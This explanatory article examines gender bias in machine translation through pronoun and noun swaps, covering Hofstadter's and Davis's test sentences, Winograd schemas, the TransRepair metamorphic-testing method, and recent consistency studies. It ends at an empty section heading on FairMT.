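# Gender bias in machine translation shown by changing a single pronoun, and what such changes reveal about reliability

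## What changing a pronoun tests in a translation

Machine translation programs such as Google Translate and DeepL make mistakes with gender, as do chatbots such as ChatGPT, which many people now use for translation. They tend to translate doctors as men and nurses as women, sometimes even when the original text states the opposite. Researchers call this tendency gender bias.

The pronoun swap is a simple way to look for gender bias. A researcher replaces "she" with "he" in an English sentence, runs both versions through a translation program and compares the results. The two English sentences form a minimal pair, meaning they are identical except for one word. Any difference between the translations therefore comes from that word or from chance, since some programs pick their words partly at random. Some differences are not mistakes, because the grammar of the other language requires them,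 and languages vary a great deal in what they require.

### How languages mark gender

Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, sort languages into three groups. Genderless languages such as Finnish and Turkish use a single pronoun for both "he" and "she", though they have separate words for "sister" and "brother". English and Danish mark gender in their pronouns and in a handful of nouns such as "actress". Spanish, Italian and Arabic have grammatical gender, which means that every noun belongs to a class such as masculine or feminine, and that articles, adjectives and some verb forms have to agree with it. When a noun names a person, its class normally follows that person's gender. Gygax, Elmiger and colleagues (2019), in *A Language Index of Grammatical Gender Dimensions*, use a finer division, which puts Basque in a separate group next to Turkish because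 it retains a few gendered forms.

The same swap should therefore change more words in some languages than in others. "He is a good friend" is "Él es un buen amigo" in Spanish, and with "she" it becomes "Ella es una buena amiga", so four of the five words change. In Turkish both sentences are "O iyi bir arkadaş", and any difference between the two translations would be suspect. When Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) translated a set of English test sentences into Basque in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, sentences that had differed only in "he" or "she" became identical, and the researchers had to delete the duplicates.

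Italian complicates the test because it usually leaves out the subject pronoun. The gender marked by "she" in English may then show only in an article, a noun ending, an adjective or a participle, or not at all. In *ConGA*, Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026) labelled every word that refers to a person in a set of English sentences, and every word that shows a person's gender in the Italian translations. They used 1,559 labels for the English and only about 750 for the Italian, mainly because the translations left out the pronouns.

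A translator into Italian also often has to specify a gender that the English leaves open. "I am happy" is "sono contento" if a man is speaking and "sono contenta" if a woman is. Human translators face the same problem. Daphne du Maurier never gives the gender of the cook in *Rebecca*, and Savoldi and colleagues recount that translators into five languages with grammatical gender each made the cook either a man or a woman.

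### One pair of sentences in Italian

*Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) gives the sentence "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" and pairs it with the same sentence using "he". To translate either one correctly, a program has to work out which noun the pronoun refers to, which is called coreference. English grammar allows both nouns, and only the knowledge that librarians know about books points to the librarian. "She" is then a gender cue, a word in the source that settles the gender of a person mentioned.

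Meta's translation model NLLB-200 translated the first sentence as "L'analista ha consultato la bibliotecaria perché sa molto di libri". With "he", it produced the same sentence with "il bibliotecario". Only the article and the noun's final vowel show which pronoun the English used. This is the required change, the difference that Italian grammar requires after the swap, and nothing else changed. "L'analista" correctly stayed the same, because the English does not give the analyst's gender and the Italian noun has one singular form for men and women.

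Sometimes a translation does not make the gender change that the pronoun requires. In March 2025 Manna and colleagues gave ChatGPT a sentence in which a cook makes soup for a housekeeper "because he helped clean the room". ChatGPT translated the housekeeper as "la governante", a woman. This sentence is hard to translate into Italian because the masculine "il governante" ordinarily means a ruler, so a translator would have to find another noun. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from September 2025 without this difficulty. ChatGPT translated a farmer whom the English calls "she" as the masculine "il contadino", although the feminine "la contadina" is an everyday word.

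A translation may fail to change when it should for two reasons. The program may have linked the pronoun to the right person, but a strong association between housekeepers and women overrode it. Or the program may have linked the pronoun to the wrong person. In the soup sentence, "he" could grammatically refer to the cook, and the translation does make the cook a man. Both sentences come from WinoMT, a large test set about people in various professions. Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025), in *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, note that its sentences are open to more than one reading, so some apparent bias in such tests may come from ambiguous test sentences.

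Checking both sentences in the pair also matters. The librarian sentence is pro-stereotypical with "she", because the pronoun fits the gender usually associated with the profession, and anti-stereotypical with "he". A program that always writes "la bibliotecaria" gets the first sentence right without using the pronoun. Minimal Pair Accuracy, a measure by Manna and colleagues, therefore gives credit only when both translations have the right gender.

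The remaining possibility is that the translation changes in a way unrelated to gender. In August 2024, Savoldi and colleagues tested "The girl met with her partner" against "The boy met with his partner", which differ by two words and so are not quite a minimal pair. Google Translate's Italian used "ha incontrato" for the girl and "incontrò" for the boy. Both mean "met", but the first is the ordinary spoken past tense and the second belongs mostly to written narrative. Changing the subject's gender gives no reason to change the tense.

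A change like this points to instability, where small differences in the input change parts of the output that should not depend on them. By itself, this isn't evidence of gender bias, because replacing "the girl" with "the tourist" might have changed the tense just as easily. To find out, a researcher needs a control swap, which replaces a word unrelated to gender. The same pair of translations does contain a sign of bias, since the girl's partner becomes a man ("il suo compagno") and the boy's partner becomes a woman ("la sua compagna"), although the English doesn't specify either partner's gender.

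The librarian example is harder to classify. The translation model mBART produced "L'analista" for the sentence with "she" and "Il analista" for the one with "he". "Il analista" is incorrect Italian, since the article should be shortened to "l'" before a vowel, and the pronoun doesn't refer to the analyst. The change may be plain instability, but "il" is a masculine article, so the model may have applied the gender of "he" to the wrong noun. One example isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

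### When the source gives no cue

A third model, OPUS-MT, gave the librarian the right gender in both sentences but began each with "L'analista si è consultato", where the masculine participle "consultato" makes the analyst a man. The English gives no cue to the analyst's gender, so the feminine "si è consultata" would have been just as acceptable. Manna and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that there is "no notion of correctness" for sentences without a cue. The number of acceptable translations also grows quickly with the number of people and gender forms. "The professor helped the kid" has four versions in Spanish if each person is either a man or a woman, and nine with the newer neutral forms "profesore" and "niñe" that Savoldi and colleagues list.

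A researcher can count a system's gender choices over many sentences to see whether they favor one gender. Rescigno and colleagues distinguish errors, where the source states a gender and the translation changes it, from bias, where the source leaves the gender open and the translations mostly choose one. Their material came from a collection of real talks. TowerInstruct, an open language model tuned for translation, assigned a gender to 250 people or groups whose gender the English left open, and 215 of those choices were masculine. Errors were much rarer. It translated 8 feminine cues as masculine and 104 correctly, and it never translated a masculine cue as feminine. The older mBART was about as lopsided on the open cases (221 masculine, 29 feminine) and clearly worse on the stated ones, getting 25 feminine cues wrong and 88 right.

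One could reasonably object to reading the 215 as bias, because Italian convention uses the masculine for mixed groups and for people of unknown gender. A human translator who followed it would also produce far more masculine forms than feminine ones. Rescigno and colleagues decided not to treat the masculine as neutral, but their comparison includes two programs and no human translator, so it cannot show how much of the imbalance comes from the programs and how much from normal Italian usage. The errors avoid this problem because a cue in the sentence determines the right answer, which is the main advantage of the pronoun swap.

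### The programs and the scores

These examples involve two kinds of system. OPUS-MT, NLLB-200 and mBART are neural networks that learned to translate largely from parallel text, which consists of sentences paired with their translations. Neural systems replaced statistical ones, which built translations from short phrases according to how often each phrase had matched another in parallel text. ChatGPT and Gemini are general language models that learned mostly from text in one language at a time, and translation is one of many tasks they do.

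For pronouns, the practical difference between translation models and general models is how much text they can take in at once. A typical translation model handles about 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), while Gemini 1.5 Pro, already an old model, could handle two million. A general model can therefore use a "she" from many pages earlier. Most research doesn't test this. Of the 133 papers that Savoldi and colleagues reviewed, 118 worked with single sentences. Results from such tests may understate how well general models translate whole documents.

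Developers usually judge translation quality with automatic scores that compare the output with a human translation, called the reference. BLEU counts the words and short word sequences the two share, and chrF does the same with character sequences. COMET, a neural network trained on human quality ratings, computes a score from the source, output and reference.

Word-matching is a poor way to check whether a translation gets gender right. Suppose the reference for the librarian sentence is NLLB-200's version with "la bibliotecaria". A translation that wrongly has "il bibliotecario" still matches eight of its ten words. OPUS-MT's version gets the gender right, but it has "si è consultato con" where the reference has "ha consultato", and "sui libri" where the reference has "di libri", so only eight of its twelve words match and it scores lower than the translation with the wrong gender.

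### The masculine default

The best-known early complaint came from Londa Schiebinger, a historian of science at Stanford University. After Spanish newspapers interviewed her in Madrid in March 2011, she put the articles through Google Translate. The translations mostly referred to her as "he" and occasionally as "it", as Schiebinger (2014) recalls in *Gendered innovations*. SYSTRAN, a rival system, made the same mistake. Spanish, like Italian, drops subject pronouns, so "dice" alone can mean "he says", "she says" or "it says", and an English translation has to choose one. The articles mentioned elsewhere that she was a woman, but the program did not use that information.

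Researchers use the term "masculine default" for a system's tendency to produce masculine forms when gender is unstated, or even when there is a feminine cue. In a column for *Nature*, Schiebinger (2014) describes a workshop in summer 2012 at which Google staff and other language experts listened for about twenty minutes and then said "We can fix that!" In February 2025, Savoldi and colleagues gave Google Translate and DeepL two Finnish sentences that used the same genderless pronoun. Both programs translated them as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse."

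Schiebinger's explanation was that "he" is more common than "she" on the web. In American books, the ratio was about four to one in the 1960s and has been about two to one since 2000. Even a ratio of two to one can produce "he" nearly every time, because a translation program normally outputs the wording it estimates to be most probable. If "dice" corresponds to "he says" in two out of three cases in the training text, and nothing else in the sentence makes "he says" less likely, such a program will output "he says" every time.

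Several counts do show a gender imbalance. According to Savoldi and colleagues, women spoke only 30% of the sentences in Europarl, a collection of European Parliament debates used to train many translation systems. In the English–French part, *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) finds more text from men in every age group except speakers in their twenties, who account for under 1% of the text in that part. In a collection of business filings, *BeanCounter* (2024) finds forms of "he" in 48.5% of the documents that contain gender pronouns (counting "they" as one) and forms of "she" in 29.8%.

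Other counts fit less well. In *The Gender-GAP Pipeline*, Muller, Alastruey and colleagues (2023) counted nouns such as "mother" and "man" in a large sample of web pages. Masculine nouns were more common on average across languages, but in English, feminine and masculine nouns were almost equally common, at 0.120% and 0.115% of all words. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) finds more female than male words in a dataset used to train language models to follow instructions.

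These exceptions weaken the simplest version of the explanation, though probably not the explanation as a whole. For a translation into Spanish, the total number of "he"s and "she"s in English matters less than how often Spanish writers use "bibliotecario" and "bibliotecaria", and the convention of the generic masculine raises the count of the masculine form for every such noun. Murillo and colleagues blame both the frequency of masculine forms and their status as the grammatical default. People show the same habit. In an experiment that *Beyond She and He* describes, people read about a person in Finnish or Turkish, with no gender given, and most then chose a picture of a man to represent that person.

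A translation system's default to the masculine can be stronger than the stereotype that a job is done by women. Murillo and colleagues had fifteen systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate, translate Basque sentences about people at work into Spanish. Fourteen of them also translated the sentences into French. The Basque sentences didn't specify gender, and every system favoured the masculine. In the Basque Country 96.5% of housekeepers are women, yet the systems used the masculine form about 24 times as often as they would have if they had matched that proportion. Nurse was the only occupation that several systems translated mostly in the feminine.

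## Hand-picked sentences: Hofstadter's "his car and her car" and Davis's list of failures

The simplest way to test a translation program is to give it a single sentence written to cause trouble. Critics of machine translation have used such sentences as evidence for decades, and several well-known ones depend on "his", "her" or "they". The critics mostly wanted to test whether the program understands what it translates, and gender was a convenient way to do that.

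### "His car and her car" in French

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist and literary translator, gave the most famous example in *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018), an essay for *The Atlantic*. His example describes a couple's house where everything comes in pairs, including "his car and her car", separate towels for each of them, and "his library and hers". In French, Google Translate rendered these as "sa voiture et sa voiture, ses serviettes et ses serviettes" and "sa bibliothèque et les siennes".

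A French possessive agrees in gender and number with the thing owned, not the owner. "Voiture" (car) is feminine, so "his car" and "her car" are both "sa voiture", and "ses" goes with any plural. Each phrase is correct by itself. If the English were only "Her car is red", swapping "her" for "his" should not change the French. The translation fails because this sentence contrasts two owners, and a French reader sees the same car listed twice. "Les siennes" is a separate mistake, since it is plural and she has one library.

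A good translator would notice the contrast and find another way to express it. Hofstadter's own version has "sa voiture à elle et sa voiture à lui", where "à elle" and "à lui" mean "belonging to her" and "belonging to him". A translator could also write that the two "ont chacun leur voiture" ("each have their own car"), which keeps the pairs but no longer mentions a man and a woman.

Hofstadter then had Google Translate turn his own French version back into English, and got "his own car and his own car". This is better evidence of a gender problem than the first result, in which the program's French lost the owners' genders without choosing one. Here the French source clearly marks one owner as female with "à elle", but the English still has "his", which fits the masculine default. *Making AI meaningful again* (2019), which uses Hofstadter's sentence to argue that neural translation lacks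 meaning, reports a different back-translation, "his car and his car" followed by "their napkins and their napkins". This version adds little because it appears to start from Google's French, which had already lost the owners' genders.

A German example is harder to interpret. A sentence in a history of the Vienna Circle says that female scholars ("Wissenschaftlerinnen") had no chance at all of a university career. Google Translate produced "scientists did not question anyway", which drops the women. "Scientists" would be a fine translation in most sentences, because English has no everyday feminine form, but this sentence is specifically about women. The rest of the clause is nonsense. A reader of the blog Language Log suggested a mundane cause, the small "f" in the German text's "in frage", which makes the noun "Frage" (question) look like a form of the verb "to ask".

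### From one mistake to a lack of understanding

Hofstadter concluded that Google Translate processes strings of letters without any idea of the situations they describe. A person reading about the cars and towels pictures a couple with matching possessions, and would see at once that "sa voiture et sa voiture" loses the distinction between his and hers. Hofstadter accepted that a machine could in principle have such ideas, but thought Google had never tried to build one.

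Victor Mair, a scholar of Chinese, replied in Language Log's *Don't blame Google Translate* (2018) that nobody should expect a machine to match a skilled human translator. He considers these programs useful for getting the gist of a text in an unfamiliar language. That is a reasonable defense of the product, but it is weaker for gender errors, because "his own car" is fluent English and the reader has no hint that it is wrong. One commenter added that many people also use Google Translate to write in languages they don't know, and they can't spot the mistakes either.

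The computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit objected to Hofstadter's reasoning in *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI*, a post on Freethought Blogs. He argued that only the quality of the translation matters, whether or not the program works the way a human does. He compared Hofstadter's complaint to denying that airplanes fly because they don't flap their wings. But he agreed with much of the criticism of the output, and conceded that Google Translate usually fell short of even good human translators.

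Shallit seems right that these are two separate questions. The French sentence is solid evidence about the program's output, since it shows that the early 2018 version could miss a contrast any human reader would catch. It is much weaker evidence about how the program worked internally. A doctoral student in language processing, commenting at Language Log, called Hofstadter's explanations of particular errors guesswork, because Google's system could in theory use the whole sentence as context and many things might have stopped it from doing so.

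Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, noted in *Google Translate fails on simple sentences* (2016) that Google Translate correctly translated "Maria mange son dîner" as "Maria eats her dinner". The French "son" could mean "his" or "her", so the program passed the reverse of Hofstadter's test. Hardly anyone would accept that one success as proof of understanding, so it's not clear why one failure should prove a lack of it.

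### Winograd schemas as translation tests

A more careful version of the idea appeared almost fifty years before Hofstadter's essay. Terry Winograd's 1970 doctoral thesis discussed a sentence in which city councilmen refuse a group of women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence". "They" refers to the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it refers to the women. A French translator needs "ils" in the first case and "elles" in the second, and Winograd used this to explain why the example mattered. He later replaced the women with "demonstrators", which made the sentence clearer but lost the point about translation, as Davis (2016) recounts in *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation*.

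Researchers now call such a pair a Winograd schema. The two sentences differ by only a few words, and each contains a pronoun whose referent can't be determined from grammar alone. Human readers easily work it out from their knowledge of the world, and the answer is different in each sentence. Davis proposed using these pairs to test translation programs. In one pair, Fred and George knock on the door of Jane and Susan's apartment, "but they did not answer" or "but they did not get an answer". In French, the first "they" should be "elles" and the second "ils". As with Minimal Pair Accuracy, a program should get credit only if both are right.

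Davis counted 33 schemas in an existing collection of 144 that would convert to this form, and 11 that would work from French into English. In one of those 11, a man lifts a girl onto "ses épaules" or "son lit superposé", which should become "his shoulders" and "her bunk bed" in English. Davis also warned against relying on stereotypes, and proposed running a schema about bullying in two versions, one with girls bullying boys and one with boys bullying girls.

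In July 2016, Google, Bing and Yandex all translated "The girls sang a song and they danced" with "ils ont dansé", although the girls are the only people in the sentence. According to Davis, the mistake is as jarring in French as "The girl sang a song and he danced" is in English. Davis then tried to construct an English sentence that any of the programs would translate with a feminine plural pronoun, and could not. This failure is more informative than the single example because it suggests that the programs hardly ever produced that pronoun. Defaulting to "ils" made some sense, since French also uses it for mixed groups and it is almost certainly the more common word.

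Some schemas require the same reasoning but involve no choice between men and women. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) gives the example of a gardener who used the shovel more than the rake "because it was poorly made". The German word for shovel is feminine and the word for rake is masculine, so the translator has to work out that "it" refers to the rake and write "er". A stereotype about men and women can't cause a mistake here. Translation systems did badly on a 2021 test set of such sentences, which suggests that some of their errors with "she" and "he" are also failures to link a pronoun to the right noun. WinoMT, the test set about professions, was developed from the same kind of sentence.

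### Davis's list, 2016 to 2023

Davis kept updating the list of simple sentences until March 2023. Many of them depend on gender, and the programs did improve. In October 2016, Google Translate used the masculine "ils" for "they" in "The girls danced and they sang a song". By December 15, after Google had moved its French translations to a neural network, it used the correct feminine "elles". Two days later Davis added one word, making the sentence "The girls danced and later they sang a song", and Google Translate went back to "ils". The error was still there in the May 2017 version.

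The same thing happened with "Pierre called to Julia and her sister but they didn't hear him". All four programs that Davis tested in December 2019 used "ils". DeepL's translation was correct by July 2021 and Google's by April 2022. Davis then tried "The doctor and her sister shouted to Jacques, but they weren't loud enough", and all four used "ils" again.

In the last version of the list, *Machine Translate fails on simple sentences*, Davis (2023) also ran the doctor sentence on ChatGPT and Bing Chat, which presumably used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both gave "ils". When Davis replaced "doctor" with "secretary", Google, Bing and ChatGPT switched to the correct "elles", while DeepL and Systran kept "ils". Davis concluded that "there is some gender bias here".

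This is probably the best evidence of gender bias on the list, because "her sister" stays the same and only the profession changes. But the two nouns behave differently in French. Writers have long used the masculine "le médecin" for women doctors too, and "ils" agrees with that noun, whereas "secrétaire" has the same form for both genders. A profession with two everyday forms, such as "boulanger" and "boulangère" (baker), would have made a cleaner comparison.

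Another item looks much more like instability. In "Pierre chatted with his neighbor and sent regards to her father", the word "her" shows that the neighbor is a woman. In August 2018 only Google made the neighbor feminine ("sa voisine"). Davis then added "he" before "sent", which still refers to Pierre and doesn't change the meaning. Google's translation changed to "sa voisin", a feminine possessive with a masculine noun, while DeepL's changed from "voisin" to the feminine "voisine". Google also changed its verb for "chatted", and Bing and DeepL used a different past tense. A preference for men can't explain why adding the same word changed the noun's gender in opposite directions in Google and DeepL. Davis (2020) tested 37 sentences based on Winograd schemas in January 2020 and likewise found translation systems very sensitive to small changes in wording.

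Some of the errors Davis lists are open to dispute. In 2016 he counted "My father's girlfriend eats his dinner" as a wrong translation of "La copine de mon père mange son dîner", but in French the dinner could well be the father's. In a clearer example from 2023, Henry sits between Marie and the stage, so the blocked view ("sa vue") has to be Marie's. All five programs that Davis could test translated it as "his view". That could be a masculine default, or the programs may tend to match possessives to the subject of the sentence. Swapping the two names would help distinguish these explanations, much as Davis had proposed for the bullying schema, but the list has no such version.

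The correct answers given on the list also contain mistakes. Davis, who doesn't speak French and relied on others for corrections, gives "Le fleuriste" instead of "La fleuriste" as the right translation for a florist whose shop is "her shop". Every program translated the florist as a man, and Davis never counts this as an error.

### What the list can't measure

Davis wrote that the collection "should under no circumstances be taken as any kind of serious benchmark". He chose sentences that some program had mistranslated. In March 2023, he included a sentence if ChatGPT or DeepL got it wrong, or if it was especially simple and any program got it wrong. ChatGPT and DeepL each got 13 of the 20 items wrong, but because sentences were chosen for such failures, the figure is almost no guide to how often the two fail in ordinary use. Davis also wrote in 2019 that whenever a program had learned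 to handle an old sentence, he looked for a new variant and usually found one after a little experimentation.

A single result can also go out of date, whether it was a pass or a failure. Davis tested "My neighbor is a woman" year after year. The correct French is "Ma voisine est une femme", and the usual mistake is the masculine "Mon voisin".

| Program | Aug 2018 | June 2019 | Dec 2019 | May 2020 | July 2021 | Apr 2022 | Mar 2023 |
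|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right |
| DeepL | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Bing | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | right |
| Systran | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | right |

Someone who tried only this sentence in June 2019 would have concluded that only DeepL handled gender properly. By May 2020, only Systran translated it correctly. DeepL was still making the mistake in 2023, although Davis considered it the strongest of the four programs for much of this period.

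Nobody seems to have tested these sentences on systems from 2025 or 2026. Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments*, an index of such tests, includes work on images and mathematics from July 2025 but nothing newer on translation. Today's chatbots are far more capable than the ChatGPT of March 2023 and would probably get most of the list right, though in September 2025 ChatGPT still translated Manna and colleagues' female farmer as a man. A rerun would be hard to interpret because the sentences and their answers have been online for years, and current models may well have seen them in training. A better test would use many new sentences, which a computer can generate, and fix the selection before anyone looks at a translation.

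## Google Translate on men and women who "do good research"

*Automatic Testing and Improvement of Machine Translation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports how Google Translate translated four English sentences into Chinese on July 23, 2019. The translation of "Men do good research in computer science" used "hen hao de yanjiu" ("very good research"). When the subject was "Women", the translation used "henduo yanjiu" ("a lot of research"). The translations differed in the same way for "Male students" and "Female students". The paper calls this clearly unfair to women in computer science.

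Chinese adjectives don't agree with the gender of a subject, so only the subject needed to change. "Hen" means "very", but it often adds little in front of an adjective, and "hen hao de" is a reasonable translation of "good". The men's sentence is therefore about right, but the women's is a mistranslation. Google also used an everyday word for "men" ("nanren") and a more formal one for "women" ("nüxing"), although its words for the male and female students are exactly parallel.

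This example swaps nouns, not pronouns, and Sun and colleagues offer it "purely for illustration purposes". They say other translation systems probably have similar problems.

Google Translate may have learned to associate good research with men. Or "hen hao de" and "henduo" may have been almost equally probable translations, so nearly any new subject could have changed the choice. The second explanation is quite plausible because "did a lot of research" is a common phrase in Chinese. The four sentences can't show which explanation is right because every subject is either male or female. Most of the paper is about the broader problem of how often changing one word disturbs the rest of a translation.

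### Testing without a correct answer

Software testers normally compare a program's output with a known correct answer. This takes a lot of work for translation, because someone has to write the answers and most sentences have many good translations. Metamorphic testing, which the computer scientist Tsong Yueh Chen and two colleagues proposed in 1998, compares a program's outputs with each other. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still check that a program gives the same sine for 1.3 and π − 1.3, because sin(x) = sin(π − x). If the values differ, at least one is wrong.

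Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the general rule as an implication. For two inputs it is:

R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here f is the program, x₁ is the original input and x₂ is the changed one. If the inputs are related by R_in, the outputs should be related by R_out. For Sun and colleagues, R_in means that one word in the sentence is replaced by another used in a similar way, and R_out means that the translations match apart from that word. A pronoun swap is also a metamorphic test, but R_out is harder to state for a language like Italian, where several other words may have to change.

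### How TransRepair compares two translations

Sun and colleagues built a program called TransRepair that makes such pairs automatically. It chooses replacements with the help of word vectors, lists of numbers that a computer calculates from the contexts in which each word appears. Words with similar uses get similar vectors, and TransRepair measures the similarity as the cosine of the angle between them:

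sim(w₁, w₂) = (v₁ · v₂) / (|v₁| |v₂|)

Two words count as interchangeable if this value is above 0.9 in both GloVe and spaCy, two separate collections of vectors. This rule produced 131,933 pairs. The words in a pair needn't mean the same thing; one of the paper's examples is "boys" and "girls".

TransRepair then replaces one noun, adjective or number in a sentence, but never a pronoun. It uses a grammar parser to discard results where the new word is a different part of speech from the old one, such as "a good one" changed to "a good another". This filter removed 79% of the candidates.

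Comparing the translations is harder, because the replaced word should be translated differently and TransRepair has no information about which part of the Chinese corresponds to it. It finds every stretch where the two translations differ and deletes these stretches one at a time. It then compares every version of one translation, including the full one, with every version of the other. The highest similarity is the consistency score.

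The Chinese translation about men has 17 characters, and the one about women has 16. They differ in the subject ("nanren" and "nüxing", two characters each) and in the description of the research ("hao de", two characters, and "duo", one). One of TransRepair's four similarity measures takes the longest sequence of characters that appears in the same order in both translations and divides its length by that of the longer translation.

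| Deleted from the men's version | Deleted from the women's version | Lengths | Shared characters | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | 17 and 16 | 13 | 0.76 |
| "nanren" | "nüxing" | 15 and 14 | 13 | 0.87 |
| "hao de" | "duo" | 15 and 15 | 13 | 0.87 |

None of the other six combinations scores higher, so the consistency score is 13/15, or 0.87. This is below the measure's threshold of 0.963, so TransRepair would report the pair as inconsistent. Sun and colleagues set the threshold by labelling 100 of Google's translations as consistent or inconsistent and choosing the value that best reproduced their labels. If Google had written "hen hao de" for the women too, deleting the two subjects would have left identical text and a score of 1.

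The method suits Chinese much better than it would suit Spanish. "Él es un buen amigo" and "Ella es una buena amiga" are both correct but would score only 0.5 if the measure counted words. The measure could also miss real mistakes. A program that used the masculine "il contadino" for a farmer in Italian, whether the English had "he" or "she", could produce two identical translations and get a perfect score.

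Even in Chinese, the threshold lets small errors through. Written Chinese has different characters for "he" and "she", and an unwanted switch between them changes only one character. If thirty characters remain after the replaced word is deleted, the score is 29/30, or 0.967, and the pair passes.

TransRepair can also repair an inconsistent translation. It translates up to 16 variants of the sentence and picks one of the translations, either the one to which the translation model assigns the highest probability or the one most similar to the others. Then it puts the translation of the original word back in. The repaired sentence about female students has "hen hao de". Choosing by similarity doesn't require access to the system's internals, and it removed 25% to 29% of the inconsistencies in Google Translate, depending on the measure. When Sun and colleagues checked a sample of the changed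 Google translations, they judged 28% better, 10% worse and the rest about the same. The repair mostly makes translations more alike, which doesn't necessarily make them more accurate.

### How often one word disturbs the rest

Sun and colleagues ran the test on 4,692 changed versions of sentences from news commentary. They tested Google Translate and a model they had trained using the Transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models. Depending on the similarity measure, 36% to 41% of Google's translations were inconsistent, as were 40% to 46% of the Transformer's.

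Two of the researchers also checked samples by hand. Of 400 changed sentences, 397 were grammatical and should have had a translation consistent with the original's. One of the other three had changed "a kind spirit" to "a sort spirit". In a sample of 298 translations, they found inconsistencies in 36% of Google's and 47% of the Transformer's. The automatic check agreed fairly well with their judgments. With the measure in the table, it flagged 113 of the Google translations, 22 of them wrongly, and missed 16 real inconsistencies.

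The researchers also counted a difference in tone, or a different spelling of a name, as an inconsistency, even though both versions may be acceptable, so these figures don't mean that a third of Google's translations were wrong. For *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (2020), He, Meister and Su rebuilt TransRepair from its description, because its code was confidential, and tried it on Google Translate and Bing with 200 sentences from CNN. Between 55% and 70.5% of its reports contained a real translation error. Their version may have done worse than the original, since they had to lower the word-similarity threshold to 0.8 to get a comparable number of word pairs.

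Synonyms cause many of the false alarms in tests like this. Xie, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation*, examined CAT, a later program that also replaces one word and compares the rest of the translations. They attributed 72.5% of CAT's false alarms on Google's English-to-Chinese translations to its failure to recognize synonyms.

*The Unreasonable Volatility of Neural Machine Translation Models* (Fadaee and Monz, 2020) provides better evidence that small changes cause actual errors. Fadaee and Monz trained a Transformer and an older type of model, a recurrent network, to translate between German and English. They then removed an adverb, inserted a common word, changed a number, or swapped a person's gender, such as by replacing "He" with "She". Human judges found that the change made the translation better or worse in 19% of cases for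 the Transformer and 26% for the recurrent network.

Some of the errors were bizarre. In a German sentence about a bus accident, changing the number of elderly passengers from 43 to 45 turned "a coach with 43 senior citizens as passengers" into "a 45-year-old coach as a passenger". If the edit had changed "he" to "she", readers might have looked for an explanation involving gender. The 19% and 26% figures combine all four kinds of edit, so they don't show whether gender swaps did more damage than the others.

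### What a gender flip proves

Because so many harmless changes disturb a translation, a single pair in which "men" and "women" get different verbs or adjectives is weak evidence of gender bias. Stronger evidence requires control swaps, which the later testing program FairMT uses.

The direction of the changes matters too. Over a large sample, general instability should damage sentences about men and women about equally, whereas bias against women should damage sentences about women more. Both pairs in the "good research" example favor men, which hints at bias. But the two pairs use nearly the same sentence, and Sun and colleagues picked them to illustrate the problem. Testing a few neutral subjects would have helped a lot. If the translations had also said that "Teachers" and "Germans" do "a lot of research", gender would be an unlikely explanation.

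The mistranslation is equally bad for the women in the sentence whatever caused it, but the cause affects what might fix it. Training text with more women described as good researchers could weaken a learned association, but it probably wouldn't do much about general instability. Adding more text of any kind may not help much either. Sun and colleagues trained their Transformer on different fractions of its data and saw no downward trend in inconsistency between 70% and 100% of the training data.

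### Consistency in 2025 and 2026

Machine translation has improved a great deal since 2019. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the company Cohere, describes the 2024 test set from WMT, an annual translation competition, as "nearly solved" for widely used languages, although the 2026 set is harder. The 2019 rates of inconsistency are therefore probably much too high for the best current systems, but there seems to be no newer count. Recent robustness tests often use misspellings instead of changes of meaning. *From SALAMANDRA to SALAMANDRATA* (2025), for example, reports tests of a translation model on English sentences with swapped, doubled and missing letters.

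Small changes to the input still affect results in other language tasks. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, all now old models, and the outputs broke the expected relation in 18% of the tests on average. When the researchers checked 937 violations by hand, only about 60% were real faults.

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, removed accents and apostrophes from French questions or added typing errors. The strongest edits lowered the accuracy of six fairly small open models by only 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points. This is reassuring, but average accuracy can stay nearly the same while individual answers change, since some wrong answers may become right as right ones become wrong. For example, removing one more accent from a mathematics question switched Qwen3-14B from the correct answer to a wrong one.

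*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has the most current figures. It tested 18 models on 136 groups of four closely related questions that people find easy, none of which involved translation, and had each model answer every question six times. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try, but its score fell to 92.4% when it had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each. The same requirement lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score from 91.2% to 63.0%.

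Images caused most of the errors, so these overall scores are a poor guide to translation. On groups of questions containing only text, the nine highest-ranked models scored between 83% and 97% on the stricter measure. Even these scores probably make the models look less reliable than they are in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong. Still, the failures look much like those in the older translation tests. When one of the top 12 models failed on a group, it usually had trouble with only one version and answered the other three correctly every time.

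About half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model answered correctly on some tries but not others. Chatbot translations vary randomly in the same way, so a researcher needs to translate each version several times before attributing a difference to "he" or "she".

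## FairMT: separating gender bias from general instability

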